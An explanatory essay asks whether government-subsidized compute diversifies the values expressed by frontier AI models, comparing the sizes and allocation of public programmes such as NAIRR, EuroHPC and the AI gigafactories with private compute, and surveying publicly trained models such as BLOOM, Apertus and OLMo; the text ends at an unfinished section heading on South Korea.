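# Does subsidized public compute diversify whose values shape frontier AI models?

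## What is the claim, and what would show that it is true?

Public compute is computing power for artificial intelligence that a government or other public body pays for or subsidizes. The term covers national programmes that grant researchers and companies time on supercomputers, and clusters that publicly funded universities run for their own staff. Governments buy it for economic growth, for science, and to depend less on foreign suppliers. A handful of large companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable AI models, and their decisions shape how the models answer questions on which people disagree. Some supporters of public compute argue that if more people had the machines to train models, the models that the public uses would reflect a wider range of values.

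That is a long way to get from hardware, and judging the argument takes some idea of how a model comes to exist.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, which training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. In pretraining, developers gather trillions of tokens from web pages, books and computer code. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after each batch of predictions the training software changes the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but may well respond to a question with another question. Developers also use "base model" to mean any existing model on which they build a new one.

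Post-training, a set of later and usually much smaller stages, turns the base model into an assistant with a characteristic way of answering. Developers show it examples of good replies. Then they usually gather preference data, which record which of two or more answers a person or a model judged better, and adjust the parameters to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Some also write a charter, which a few call a constitution, listing principles for judging or guiding the answers in training. A cheaper method is distillation, in which developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model.

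A company then chooses how to release the model. It can keep the parameters private and sell access over the internet, or publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and train further. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and recipe. A derivative model is one made by training an existing model further. *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments by Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), points out that most of what people call open-source AI is open-weight only.

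Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, a rule of thumb gives

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Apertus is a fully open Swiss model built by two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. According to EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*, the larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A single chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need roughly 500 years to do this, but Apertus was trained on Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 chips. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so training the finished model on a further billion tokens would take about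 15,000 times less. A frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability available at the time, takes much more compute to train than Apertus did.

### Values, knowledge and language

"Values" here means systematic leanings on questions without an agreed answer, such as how far a grown child should defer to parents or whether the state should reduce inequality. A single reply proves little, so the evidence is the pattern of a model's answers or choices over many such questions, called its value profile. "Lab defaults" means the value profile that the large companies' models show when nobody asks for a particular perspective.

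Knowing a culture is different from sharing its values, because questions about a culture have right answers. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with multiple-choice questions in six languages, drawn from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. One question was which festival did not belong to the four major holidays of Korea's Joseon era. GPT-4o, an American model from 2024, beat the Korean company Naver's model on the Korean questions by about 16 percentage points and a Thai-specialized model on the Thai questions by about 27. Of the models from outside the United States, only Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came first in its home language, Chinese. These are poor results for models whose selling point is local understanding, but they aren't evidence about the models' values. A model could answer every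 question correctly and still give a Californian company's default answer on filial duty, and a model that scores badly could still hold values that differ from those of American models.

A model's fluency in a language also doesn't show which opinions it expresses in that language. EPFL first announced that Apertus had "fluency" in over 1000 languages, then changed the word to "capability", but neither word describes the model's opinions.

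The public statements are also ambiguous about whether "values" describes the project or the model's answers. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) presented Apertus as built with Swiss values in mind and listed transparency, multilingual capabilities and public service, which describe how a project works and whom it serves. In USI's *Apertus*, Andrea-Emilio Rizzoli, who directs a Swiss AI institute, said the aim was for the model's answers to "align with the principles of Swiss democracy" and that people check the responses for this. His claim is about the model's value profile, and a test could prove it wrong.

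A regional model is one made for a particular country, language or region, regardless of who paid for it. A sovereign model comes from a national programme or has state backing, and its makers present it as a domestic alternative to foreign models. Chae and colleagues found no agreed definition of "sovereign" and used a looser one that includes private companies' models, including derivatives of Llama 3, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Much of the evidence on values concerns regional models, few of which were trained on subsidized compute.

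### The case for public compute

The founding document of the American programme is the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), a plan for a National AI Research Resource that would give researchers and students computing, data and training. According to its covering letter, unequal access limits "the diversity of researchers in the field and the breadth of ideas", and so contributes to biases embedded in AI systems. The Task Force wrote that wider access would bring new ideas "that would not otherwise materialize" and create the conditions for systems "inclusive by design".

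This argument is mainly about people and only secondarily about models. It is also about bias, which complicates the wider claim. A bias is a fault that every developer should remove, and if they all succeeded, models might end up more alike.

Two years later, the same kind of spending had a different purpose. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for better access to large-scale computing for startups and academics, to help produce "leading open models founded on American values". CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from a Georgetown University research centre, lists the NAIRR pilot among the means. The plan treats American values as a single set and American models as rivals to Chinese ones, and it states no wish for variety among the American models.

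European officials have linked values to computing infrastructure most directly. *Resilience 2.0*, from heise online, reported the European Commission's reasoning that the EU should develop AI based on its fundamental values, needs its own models to do so, and must therefore invest in large-scale infrastructure. Asset Finance Connect quoted the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, as promising that with "gigafactories", very large computing centres, computational power "won't be a monopoly of a few". In a speech published by the Luxembourg government (2026), the country's prime minister asked "Who builds the models?" and warned that if the answer lay outside Europe, Europe's future would too.

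The EU also limits time on its AI supercomputers to proposals for trustworthy and ethical AI "in line with Union values", under the adopted text of *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards an EuroHPC initiative* (Council of the European Union, 2024). This condition might make European models differ from American ones but resemble each other.

Britain's plan is more explicit about values than any of these. Matt Clifford, who wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), argued that AI systems will give whoever decides "what values they reflect" huge influence over people's lives. But he wants Britain to gain that influence through "national champions", British companies at the frontier. He wants public compute partly to "empower academics and startups to train AI models", and expects it to be the smallest part of the country's compute supply.

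Jensen Huang, chief executive of NVIDIA, which sells AI chips, told the 2024 World Governments Summit in Dubai that every country should own the production of its own intelligence. *NVIDIA CEO* (Caulfield), the company's own report, contains the most quoted line: "It codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history." *Create your own sovereign AI infrastructure, Nvidia's Jensen Huang tells WGS Dubai* (Scaria) gives a fuller quotation, in which "it" refers to the data rather than, as people usually assume, to sovereign AI: "Your country owns the data; it codifies your culture". Huang advised countries to turn that data into a national language model. A culture's texts plausibly carry its values, but whether a model trained on them will adopt those values in its answers is a separate question that needs testing.

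### The sceptics' reply

A sceptic can accept every complaint about concentration and still expect the subsidy to produce more copies of existing models. Newcomers have little money and need to show results, and adapting a downloaded model is cheaper than building one from scratch. Lu and colleagues write that a government taking this route inherits the general capabilities of a globally developed model and adds local knowledge and norms. It presumably also inherits the model's leanings, except where its own training shifts them. Building from scratch, they write, gives control over everything, "including the values and knowledge embedded in the system", but can be prohibitively expensive.

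Formal control over a model may give a team little influence over its values in practice. A team that trains a model from scratch still draws on the same public web as other developers (about 60 percent of the Apertus pretraining text was English), and it may use preference data from elsewhere or distil from a large company's model. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work in which even models trained only on Arabic showed Western biases.

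The claim depends heavily on whether pretraining or post-training fixes most of a model's leanings. If pretraining does, models derived from an existing one will resemble it, and only a large compute grant will let a newcomer build one with a different outlook. If post-training does, a small team can change a downloaded model's outlook with little compute, and any resulting diversity owes more to open weights than to the public supercomputer. Sceptics have an argument in either case, but the claim is strongest if pretraining matters a great deal and newcomers pretrain differently.

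### Five links that can fail

The claim holds only if each step from the grant to the public holds.

| Link | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The subsidy reaches new trainers | Allocation records show large grants to groups outside the big companies that could not have paid | The time goes to established developers, or in portions too small to train a general model |
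| They train models of their own | Groups release general models and credit the public machine | The grants yield papers, narrow scientific tools and light adaptations of other people's models |
| They choose different values | Developers write their own charter or gather preference data from a new population | They reuse the large companies' data, or distil from their models |
| The models measurably differ | Value profiles sit apart from lab defaults, in the intended direction, across repeated tests | The profiles overlap, or the gap disappears when testers reword the questions |
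| The models have influence | Many people use them, or large companies adopt their data and methods | Few people use them and nobody copies them |

A few of these tests are easy to misread. A weak model that answers half at random will differ from lab defaults even if its answers reflect no consistent view, so a measured gap doesn't establish different values until testers have ruled out incompetence. Even a real gap could come from a quirk of the data rather than anyone's choice, and then the models would be more varied without any new group of people having shaped them.

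Imanol Schlag, who helps lead the Apertus project, said in a July 2026 statement from CSCS (2026) that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Such a publicly trained model can still reach its own users, but it can influence frontier models only indirectly, for example if large companies use its data or methods, or hire the people who built it.

The whole chain can also be unlikely to hold even if each link is likely to. For illustration, if each of the five links has a 70 percent chance of holding once the ones before it hold, the chance that all five hold is about 17 percent.

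The NAIRR Task Force wanted evaluators to work in much this way, starting from a "theory of change" that traces how spending leads to results. But its sample metrics cover things such as users, their demographics, processor hours, startups, publications and tools for trustworthy AI. None of them measures how a model answers a contested question, so a programme could score well on all of them without its sponsors knowing whether anyone's values had influenced a model.

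### The counterfactual problem

Even if all five links hold for a model, it supports the claim only if it would not have existed, or would have been different, without the subsidy. A company might have rented the same chips commercially, in which case the grant saved it money. A university might have tuned a downloaded model and got much the same value profile.

Thomas Schulthess, the director of CSCS, said of Apertus, "Training this model is only possible because of our strategic investment in Alps." He runs the machine, so he has an interest in saying this, but the claim is believable for a pretraining run of that size at a public university. Even if Apertus could not have existed without Alps, Swiss researchers might still have made another model with the same leanings.

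The Task Force asked for comparison with "counterfactuals" wherever possible, and suggested projecting forward from the years before the programme or looking at a similar research field that had no such resource. A closer test for values would compare what teams released after narrowly winning a large allocation with what other teams released after narrowly missing one. Another would have one team make two assistants for the same public, using the same charter and preference data, but pretrain one from scratch on a public supercomputer and adapt the other from an open-weight model. If the two gave the same answers on contested questions, the supercomputer would not have produced different values, though it might still have provided transparency, better Romansh or independence from a foreign supplier.

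## How much computing do public programmes supply, and who receives it?

The first step in the argument is that subsidized computing reaches people who could not otherwise train a general model. This depends on how much computing a programme has and, at least as much, on how the programme divides it.

### The main programmes

In the United States, NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024. It pools computing that federal agencies, universities and companies already have. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, and GovExec (2026) reported that the National Science Foundation (NSF) is now turning it into a permanent programme. NSF counts more than 800 research projects so far and more than 25 private partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will get $35 million over five years to run a portal, support users and coordinate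 the suppliers. This new funding is much smaller than the $2.6 billion over six years that the NAIRR Task Force had requested, and it pays for running the programme rather than for chips.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body in which 38 countries take part, buys supercomputers jointly with the countries that host them. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update*, at the start of 2026 these machines had 30,324 GPUs, the chips used for most AI training, and another 27,104 were still to come. The purchases cost about €1.2 billion, of which the EU paid a little under half.

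EuroHPC is building 19 "AI Factories" around these machines, which combine a supercomputer suited to AI with data, training and advice. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the investment in them at €2.6 billion. At the start of 2026, six were lending time on older supercomputers until their new ones arrived, and ten more were waiting for a system that EuroHPC had yet to buy or install. The far larger "gigafactories" are still at the tender stage.

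Other governments have taken different approaches. The table lists the programme sizes they announced, mostly in 2024 and 2025. The usual unit is the H100, a chip NVIDIA released in 2022.

| Programme | Size or budget | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, United States | Equivalent of about 5,000 H100s early in the pilot | Researchers and educators; start-ups and small firms with federal grants |
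| EuroHPC and its AI Factories | 30,324 GPUs, 27,104 more coming | Researchers, public bodies and companies, with free support for start-ups and small firms |
| EU gigafactories (planned) | Up to seven sites, each with at least 75,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents; about €30 billion | Paying customers, plus users chosen by the EU and its member states |
| UK AI Research Resource | About 5,400 chips in Bristol and a smaller machine in Cambridge; a twentyfold expansion planned by 2030 | Researchers and start-ups |
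| Alps, Switzerland | More than 10,000 chips | Mainly researchers |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.2 billion over five years; some 38,000 GPUs by late 2025 | Start-ups, researchers and public bodies, at a subsidized hourly price |
| South Korea's sovereign model project | Computing, data and other support for five teams chosen in August 2025 | Mostly large companies |
| GENIAC, Japan | Subsidies for computing since 2024 | Companies and universities that develop large models |
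| Canada's compute strategy | C$2 billion, up to C$300 million of it for smaller firms' computing bills | Researchers and companies |
| Empire AI, New York | About $400 million at its launch in 2024 | Researchers at member universities |

The Indian scheme and part of the Canadian one subsidize time on privately owned chips. A start-up can use such a subsidy to train whatever it could have trained on a public supercomputer, but the state does not acquire a computer of its own.

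### One model against the frontier

Apertus, which is among the largest models trained from scratch on a public machine, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The research group Epoch AI has estimated about 2 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). Apertus therefore took about a third as much computing as GPT-4, the leading model of two years earlier, and about an eightieth as much as Grok 4, a leading model of its own year. If CSCS had reserved Alps for one project and run 10,000 chips continuously at the rate assumed earlier (4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each), matching Grok 4 would have taken about four years.

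There is a similar gap between the largest public and private machines. According to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, the largest known public AI supercomputer in May 2025 was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It had less than a quarter of the performance of the largest private one, xAI's Colossus, which had about 200,000 chips. El Capitan is used mainly for nuclear weapons research, so outside model developers couldn't expect much time on it.

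The private sector's share of the world's AI supercomputing rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, Epoch AI found. Public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year, while private capacity grew 2.7-fold. If both rates held for one more year, the private share would reach about 86 percent. A different Epoch AI series, which tracks who owns the chips, also points towards concentration. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had a combined share of 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent early in 2024.

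These shares somewhat overstate the disadvantage of a public project. A privately owned chip may be used to serve a bank's customers or rank advertisements, and Epoch AI thinks that most AI computing probably does not go to the frontier developers. A newcomer also competes with the few largest training runs rather than the whole private stock, and for that comparison the size of a single grant matters more than anyone's market share.

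### Who gets the time

NAIRR divides its computing among many small projects. According to a copy of the pilot's call on the grants site Granted AI, researchers and educators at American universities, non-profits and public agencies can apply, as can start-ups and small businesses that hold federal grants. Awards last twelve months. Large companies cannot apply, so in this respect the programme does reach people outside them.

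Individual recipients get little computing. CSET estimated that the computing set aside for AI projects early in the NAIRR pilot totalled about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train GPT-3.5 once but not GPT-4. This national total is half of what it took to train Apertus. Even if only the first 35 projects had shared it equally, each would have received about a seventieth of the computing used for Apertus.

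The pool has presumably grown since then. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a guide for staff at the University of California, Riverside, recommends the programme for training jobs on "hundreds" of high-end GPUs. But training Apertus on 300 chips at the same assumed rate would take about 20 months, much longer than an award lasts. The guide also lists credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These may be very useful for research, but they subsidize the use of large companies' models and produce no alternative to them.

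The projects are about what one would expect from grants of this size. According to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*, the first recipients were studying the safety of language models, privacy and synthetic data, or applying AI to areas such as permafrost mapping and medical imaging. One was developing a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt) for aquatic sciences. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported that six of its projects had won time from NAIRR or an older federal programme, INCITE, all to train and test foundation models for science. One success featured in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* is a model that recognizes insects, weeds and plant diseases, trained on more than 134 million images.

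None of these examples is a general-purpose assistant. The agencies chose which of their more than 800 grants to publicize, so one of the others could have supported such an assistant. But the agencies would have had good reason to advertise a public rival to ChatGPT if they had funded one.

EuroHPC reports that by the start of 2026 it had awarded 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects in all fields of science, an average of about 62,000 each. A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer. If every node had four H100s, the average grant would have supplied about 3.6 × 10²³ operations, an eighteenth of an Apertus run. The true average is lower, because many of the nodes have slower GPUs or none.

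Some awards were much larger than that average, and a few of them were specifically for general models. In 2024, four start-ups were chosen from 94 proposals in the Large AI Grand Challenge, a competition run with the European Commission, according to CORDIS. They shared €1 million and 8 million hours on two supercomputers, according to LUMI, the Finnish centre that hosts one of them. If these were GPU hours and were split equally, each start-up could have done about a seventh of an Apertus run on chips of that generation. A second competition in 2026 had one winner, bringing the total to five prizes for large AI models, compared with more than two thousand projects. Five is a minimum, since other teams have trained language models with time from EuroHPC's ordinary calls.

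A few governments have concentrated their support much more. The Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus, started with more than 10 million GPU hours on Alps. India's government promised a single start-up, Sarvam, the use of 4,096 H100s for six months in 2025, which at the assumed rate is enough for four Apertus runs. South Korea supported five teams, but four came from established companies or their subsidiaries (Naver, SK Telecom, LG and the games company NCSoft), and only Upstage was an independent start-up. Its project may well produce a model with Korean leanings, but it does little to increase the number of organizations that can train one.

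### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The largest award Europe has offered for a general model is well below frontier size. EuroHPC JU (2026) announced in February that the Frontier AI Grand Challenge would pick one project to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters and give it up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. According to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), the organizers hoped for models that outperform the world's best existing systems. That aim probably favoured experienced developers over, say, a university group with an unusual idea about values.

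On 19 June, the European Commission named the winner, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The consortium is to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. Domyn is a Milan firm formerly called iGenius (Trabucchi, *Frontier AI Grand Challenge*), and it describes its business as "sovereign AI for highly regulated industries" (Domyn, 2026). So the award went to an established AI company, though one far smaller and much less well known than the American developers.

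EuroHPC's installed and expected GPUs total about 57,000, and 2.5 percent of them is about 1,400. Running for a year at the assumed rate, which is generous for the older chips, these would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is almost three times the computing used to train Apertus and slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

That amount of computing could train a dense model with 400 billion parameters on about 7.5 trillion tokens, half as many as were used to train Apertus. The rules also allow a mixture-of-experts model, which could train on many more tokens because it uses only some of its parameters for each one. But the Commission wants a model "at the forefront of global AI capabilities", and the prize would supply perhaps a thirtieth of the computing used to train Grok 4. To meet that goal, Domyn's consortium would need either much better methods than its rivals or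 other sources of computing.

EuroHPC's 57,000 GPUs, all working for a year, would perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the estimate for Grok 4. In practice nobody could use them that way, because the chips are of different kinds and sit in supercomputers hundreds of kilometres apart, and climate scientists and drug researchers need them too. But the total suggests that Europe's grants are far below frontier size largely because its governments chose to spread the computing over many sites and thousands of users.

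### Who would control a gigafactory

The gigafactories are meant to close the gap in scale. Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy, summarizes the plan in *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) as up to four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000. Eighteen member states have agreed to take part in the joint purchase, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

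The usual headline figure is €30 billion, and EuroHPC's preliminary slides from June break down the EU's share. In the first phase, the EU would give each medium site €100 million and each large one €200 million, for a total of €1 billion across all seven. The second phase would add €400 million per medium site and €800 million per large one, or €4 billion more. Member states would at least match the EU's contribution, bringing public money to about €10 billion. Private investors would supply the other €20 billion, so the EU and the states would each pay roughly 17 percent of the total. Only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments have yet to adopt.

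Control depends more on what the public gets for its one-third share than on the exact percentage. EU law let governments either help pay for the chips directly or promise to buy computing time once a site was running. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the tender took the second route. The EU's purchases are capped at 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. A private consortium therefore finances and runs the machine, and public bodies are its guaranteed customers.

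A public institution decides who trains what on a public supercomputer such as Alps, but governments will decide this on a gigafactory only for the computing time they buy. In guidance issued before the tender, EuroHPC JU told member states that they would receive a percentage of a site's capacity over five years and that each could allocate its own portion. The operator sells the rest. Much of it may go to the American cloud companies known as hyperscalers, because the tender allows them to act as "anchor customers", whose long contracts make a site profitable. They may run their portion independently, and their services need not meet all the conditions on European sovereignty.

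Open Future objects that the companies with enough demand to fill such sites will probably include the ones whose dominance the programme is supposed to reduce. That seems right for the private portion, but the public portion is the important one for diversity of values, and it could be large. Suppose governments paid a third of the money for a site with 100,000 H100s and received a third of its computing time. If they gave all of that time to one team, the team could repeat the Apertus run in under six days and do a run the size of Grok 4's in about 14 months. No public programme offers anything close to that now, and EuroHPC's record so far suggests that governments would not give one team so much while thousands of others were applying.

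Governments would also keep some influence over the private side. The June slides require a consortium's coordinator to be under European control, and they set up a supervisory body of the Commission and the states that pay. Bidders also compete partly on the price they offer public users. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) gives an example of the kind of owner to expect, a group made up of Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the cloud firms Nscale and Verda, and Skeleton. These companies sell networks, hardware and computing time. They have no obvious reason to care how a customer's model answers questions about filial duty, which may help customers whose views differ from the government's.

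The first deadline for bids for the EU's AI gigafactories was 12 November 2026. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had extended it to 3 December after receiving none. Bidders for large contracts usually wait until the last days, so the lack of bids may mean little. The notice in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) then moved the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 because some states had not finished committing their money. EuroHPC JU expects operations to begin within 18 months of the selection in early 2027 (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026), so a model trained at a gigafactory is unlikely to appear before 2028, when the largest private sites will also have grown.

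### Too small, or built for something else?

These figures may mean that public programmes are too small. If the models people use are frontier models, and a typical grant pays for a few percent of a model that was itself far from the frontier, the money cannot change whose values reach the public. More money might not help either if agencies divided it the same way.

Frontier models may be the wrong standard for judging public computing. Interface, a European policy institute, argues in *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026) that governments should judge it by what it does for firms that apply AI in particular industries. Its researchers interviewed people at ten Polish organizations, including five start-ups in healthcare, space and defence. None of the start-ups was building a frontier language model. They wanted free computing with little paperwork, protection for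 their data and an easy way to move to a commercial cloud later. Access to a gigafactory was not among their priorities.

This is weak evidence about demand. Neither of Poland's two AI Factories was running yet, so the firms were describing expected needs, and the researchers had deliberately chosen sectors that the EU considers strategic. However, the study's account of what the programmes are for fits the official documents well. It quotes a description of the AI Factories as equipped for "mainly middle-range AI models". In the announcement of the last six selected (EuroHPC JU, 2025), only the one in Kraków listed large language models among its target sectors. The others mostly listed fields such as health, agriculture, energy and cybersecurity.

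The second reading is fairer to the programmes, but it gives little support to the claim that public computing diversifies the values in frontier AI models. A start-up that uses public computing to find tumours in scans has benefited as its government intended, but its work doesn't change how chatbots answer contested questions. Politicians who justify the same budget by citing European or Swiss values are promising something that most of the grants were not designed to deliver.

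Both readings also assume that changing a model's values requires training a large model from scratch. If adapting an existing one is enough, ordinary grants already provide ample compute. On the optimistic assumption above, the average EuroHPC award would be enough to train an existing 70-billion-parameter model on more than 800 billion additional tokens. Post-training usually takes a small fraction of that. A university group with a typical allocation could not have built Apertus, but it could post-train a downloaded model of the same size many times, each time with a different charter or preference data from a different population.

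## Which models have been trained from scratch on public and academic machines?

Most grants of public computing are too small to train a general language model, but a few are large enough. Since 2022, universities, public laboratories and subsidized companies have trained at least a dozen such models from scratch, starting with random parameters instead of someone else's trained ones.

### BLOOM and the EuroHPC models

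BLOOM was the early landmark. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers organized by the company Hugging Face, trained it in 2022 on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. The French public bodies CNRS and GENCI contributed computing worth about €3 million. BLOOM's training text covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

Training BLOOM took slightly more computing than OpenAI had used for GPT-3 two years earlier. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that same summer, using about 50 times as much computing as BLOOM took. Three years later, Grok 4 took about 80 times as much as Apertus, so by this measure academic developers had come no closer to the frontier.

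The table compares BLOOM with some later models. The last column estimates training compute using the rule of thumb. For Solar Open and Sarvam-105B, which are mixture-of-experts models, the estimate counts only the parameters used for each token.

| Model and year | Developer | Machine | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Operations (10²³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | BigScience | Jean Zay, France | 176 | 0.37 | 4 |
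| Minerva-7B, 2024 | Sapienza University of Rome | Leonardo, Italy | 7 | 2.5 | 1 |
| ALIA-40B, 2025 | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 40 | about 9 | 22 |
| EuroLLM-22B, 2025 | European universities and companies | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 22 | 4 | 5 |
| Apertus-70B, 2025 | ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS | Alps, Switzerland | 70 | 15 | 63 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, 2025 | Allen Institute for AI, United States | 1,024 H100s | 32 | 6.1 | 12 |
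| Solar Open, 2025 | Upstage, South Korea | Subsidized rented chips | 102 (12 per token) | about 20 | 14 |
| Sarvam-105B, 2026 | Sarvam, India | Subsidized rented chips | 105 (10 per token) | 12 | 7 |

Three of these models were trained on EuroHPC supercomputers. Minerva's developers used roughly equal amounts of Italian and English text. ALIA, the Spanish government's project, covers 35 European languages and gives extra weight to Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. EuroLLM, which the EU helped to fund, covers the 24 official EU languages and 11 others.

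OpenEuroLLM is a larger consortium of about 20 universities, companies and computing centres. It began in February 2025 with a three-year plan to build open models for all the EU's languages. Its budget was €37 million, a little over half of it from the EU. Its early releases were small single-language models for researchers, not assistants for the public.

The European models vary a lot in ability. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) compared many of them on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, the technical report on the first Apertus. Minerva-7B got 31 percent, barely better than guessing, which makes it a poor subject for a test of values. Salamandra-7B, a smaller model from the same family as ALIA-40B, got 52 percent, a preview of EuroLLM-22B got 65 percent and Apertus-70B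 got 70 percent. Meta's Llama 3.3, the same size as Apertus-70B and nine months older, got 88 percent.

### Apertus

Apertus is the clearest case of a public institution learning to train a large model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call the 70-billion-parameter version the first fully open model at its scale. Its training text came from 1,811 languages. Swisscom (2025), the telecoms company that helped pay for Apertus, said the other funders were CSCS, which provided the computing time, and the board that oversees the two universities.

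Most of the engineering problems arose because Alps was built for science in general. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes a machine that also runs climate and weather models. When the Apertus team checked which websites had opted out of AI training, internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack, which could have cut off other scientists' access to outside services. Reading the training data strained the shared storage. To meet the release deadlines, staff temporarily moved nodes from other users to Apertus.

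The main run lasted about three months and took more than 6 million GPU hours. Dividing the total operations by the GPU time gives about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per GPU per second, roughly a quarter less than the rate assumed in the earlier estimates. Grants elsewhere may therefore support somewhat less training than estimated.

CSCS and the universities released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. They made it by training the first version further, so there is no wholly new successor yet. According to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the project's page for the smaller model, the 70-billion-parameter model has now been trained on 17 trillion tokens, 2 trillion more than before. It can interpret images and sound, and users can make it reason at length before answering. Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) reports that Apertus 2.0 is planned for 2027.

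The update helped, but Apertus still trails much smaller open-weight models. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares it with several other models on the same tests, with lengthy reasoning switched off. The tests include MATH, a set of competition problems, and SwitzerlandQA, which the Apertus team wrote and which covers Swiss regional knowledge.

| Model | MMLU | MATH | SwitzerlandQA |
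|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 70.1 | 27.8 | 67.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 76.5 | 52.9 | 69.8 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 69.0 | 38.0 | 66.3 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 80.1 | 65.3 | 61.4 |
| K2-V2 70B | 88.1 | 72.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (Alibaba) | 89.5 | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 90.5 | 78.7 | 77.8 |

Google's Gemma 4 31B has less than half as many parameters as Apertus but does better on questions about Switzerland. On GPQA, a set of very hard four-option science questions, Apertus 1.5 scored 32 percent and Gemma 4 scored 72 percent. Neither Gemma 4 31B nor Qwen3.5 27B is a frontier model, so Apertus trails the best models by more than these figures show. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, told Swissinfo that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

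### Fully open models from outside Europe

A fully open model can start without a government grant, as OLMo did. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, is a non-profit laboratory in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up and funded. But the institute trained its first OLMo model in 2024 partly on LUMI, the publicly funded EuroHPC machine in Finland, and in 2025 the NSF promised $75 million for a project the institute leads to build open models for science. NVIDIA added $77 million.

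Lu and colleagues list OLMo 3.1's main training run at about 1.4 million GPU hours, or $2.75 million. At that rate, about $2 an hour, the Apertus run would have cost at least $12 million. OLMo 3.1 used about a fifth as much training compute as Apertus and beats Apertus 1.5 on most of the English tests, while Apertus does slightly better on a multilingual version of MMLU.

K2-V2 is also fully open and comes from a university in Abu Dhabi funded by the emirate's government. It did much better than Apertus on knowledge and mathematics but followed instructions poorly. On one test, it followed every instruction in only 31 percent of prompts, compared with 88 percent for Apertus 1.5. The Technology Innovation Institute, another state body in Abu Dhabi, makes the Falcon models. According to Lu and colleagues, the largest Falcon-H1 used more than half as much training compute as Apertus. So the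 academic and government models already come from places with quite different politics.

In India, Sarvam trained a small model for the major Indian languages in 2024. In February 2026 it presented two models for 22 Indian languages, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, both trained from scratch with a government subsidy. It compared the larger one with open-weight models of similar size, including one OpenAI released in 2025, rather than with frontier models. At about the same time, BharatGen, a government-funded consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, presented a 17-billion-parameter model for the same languages.

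### What counts as "from scratch" in South Korea

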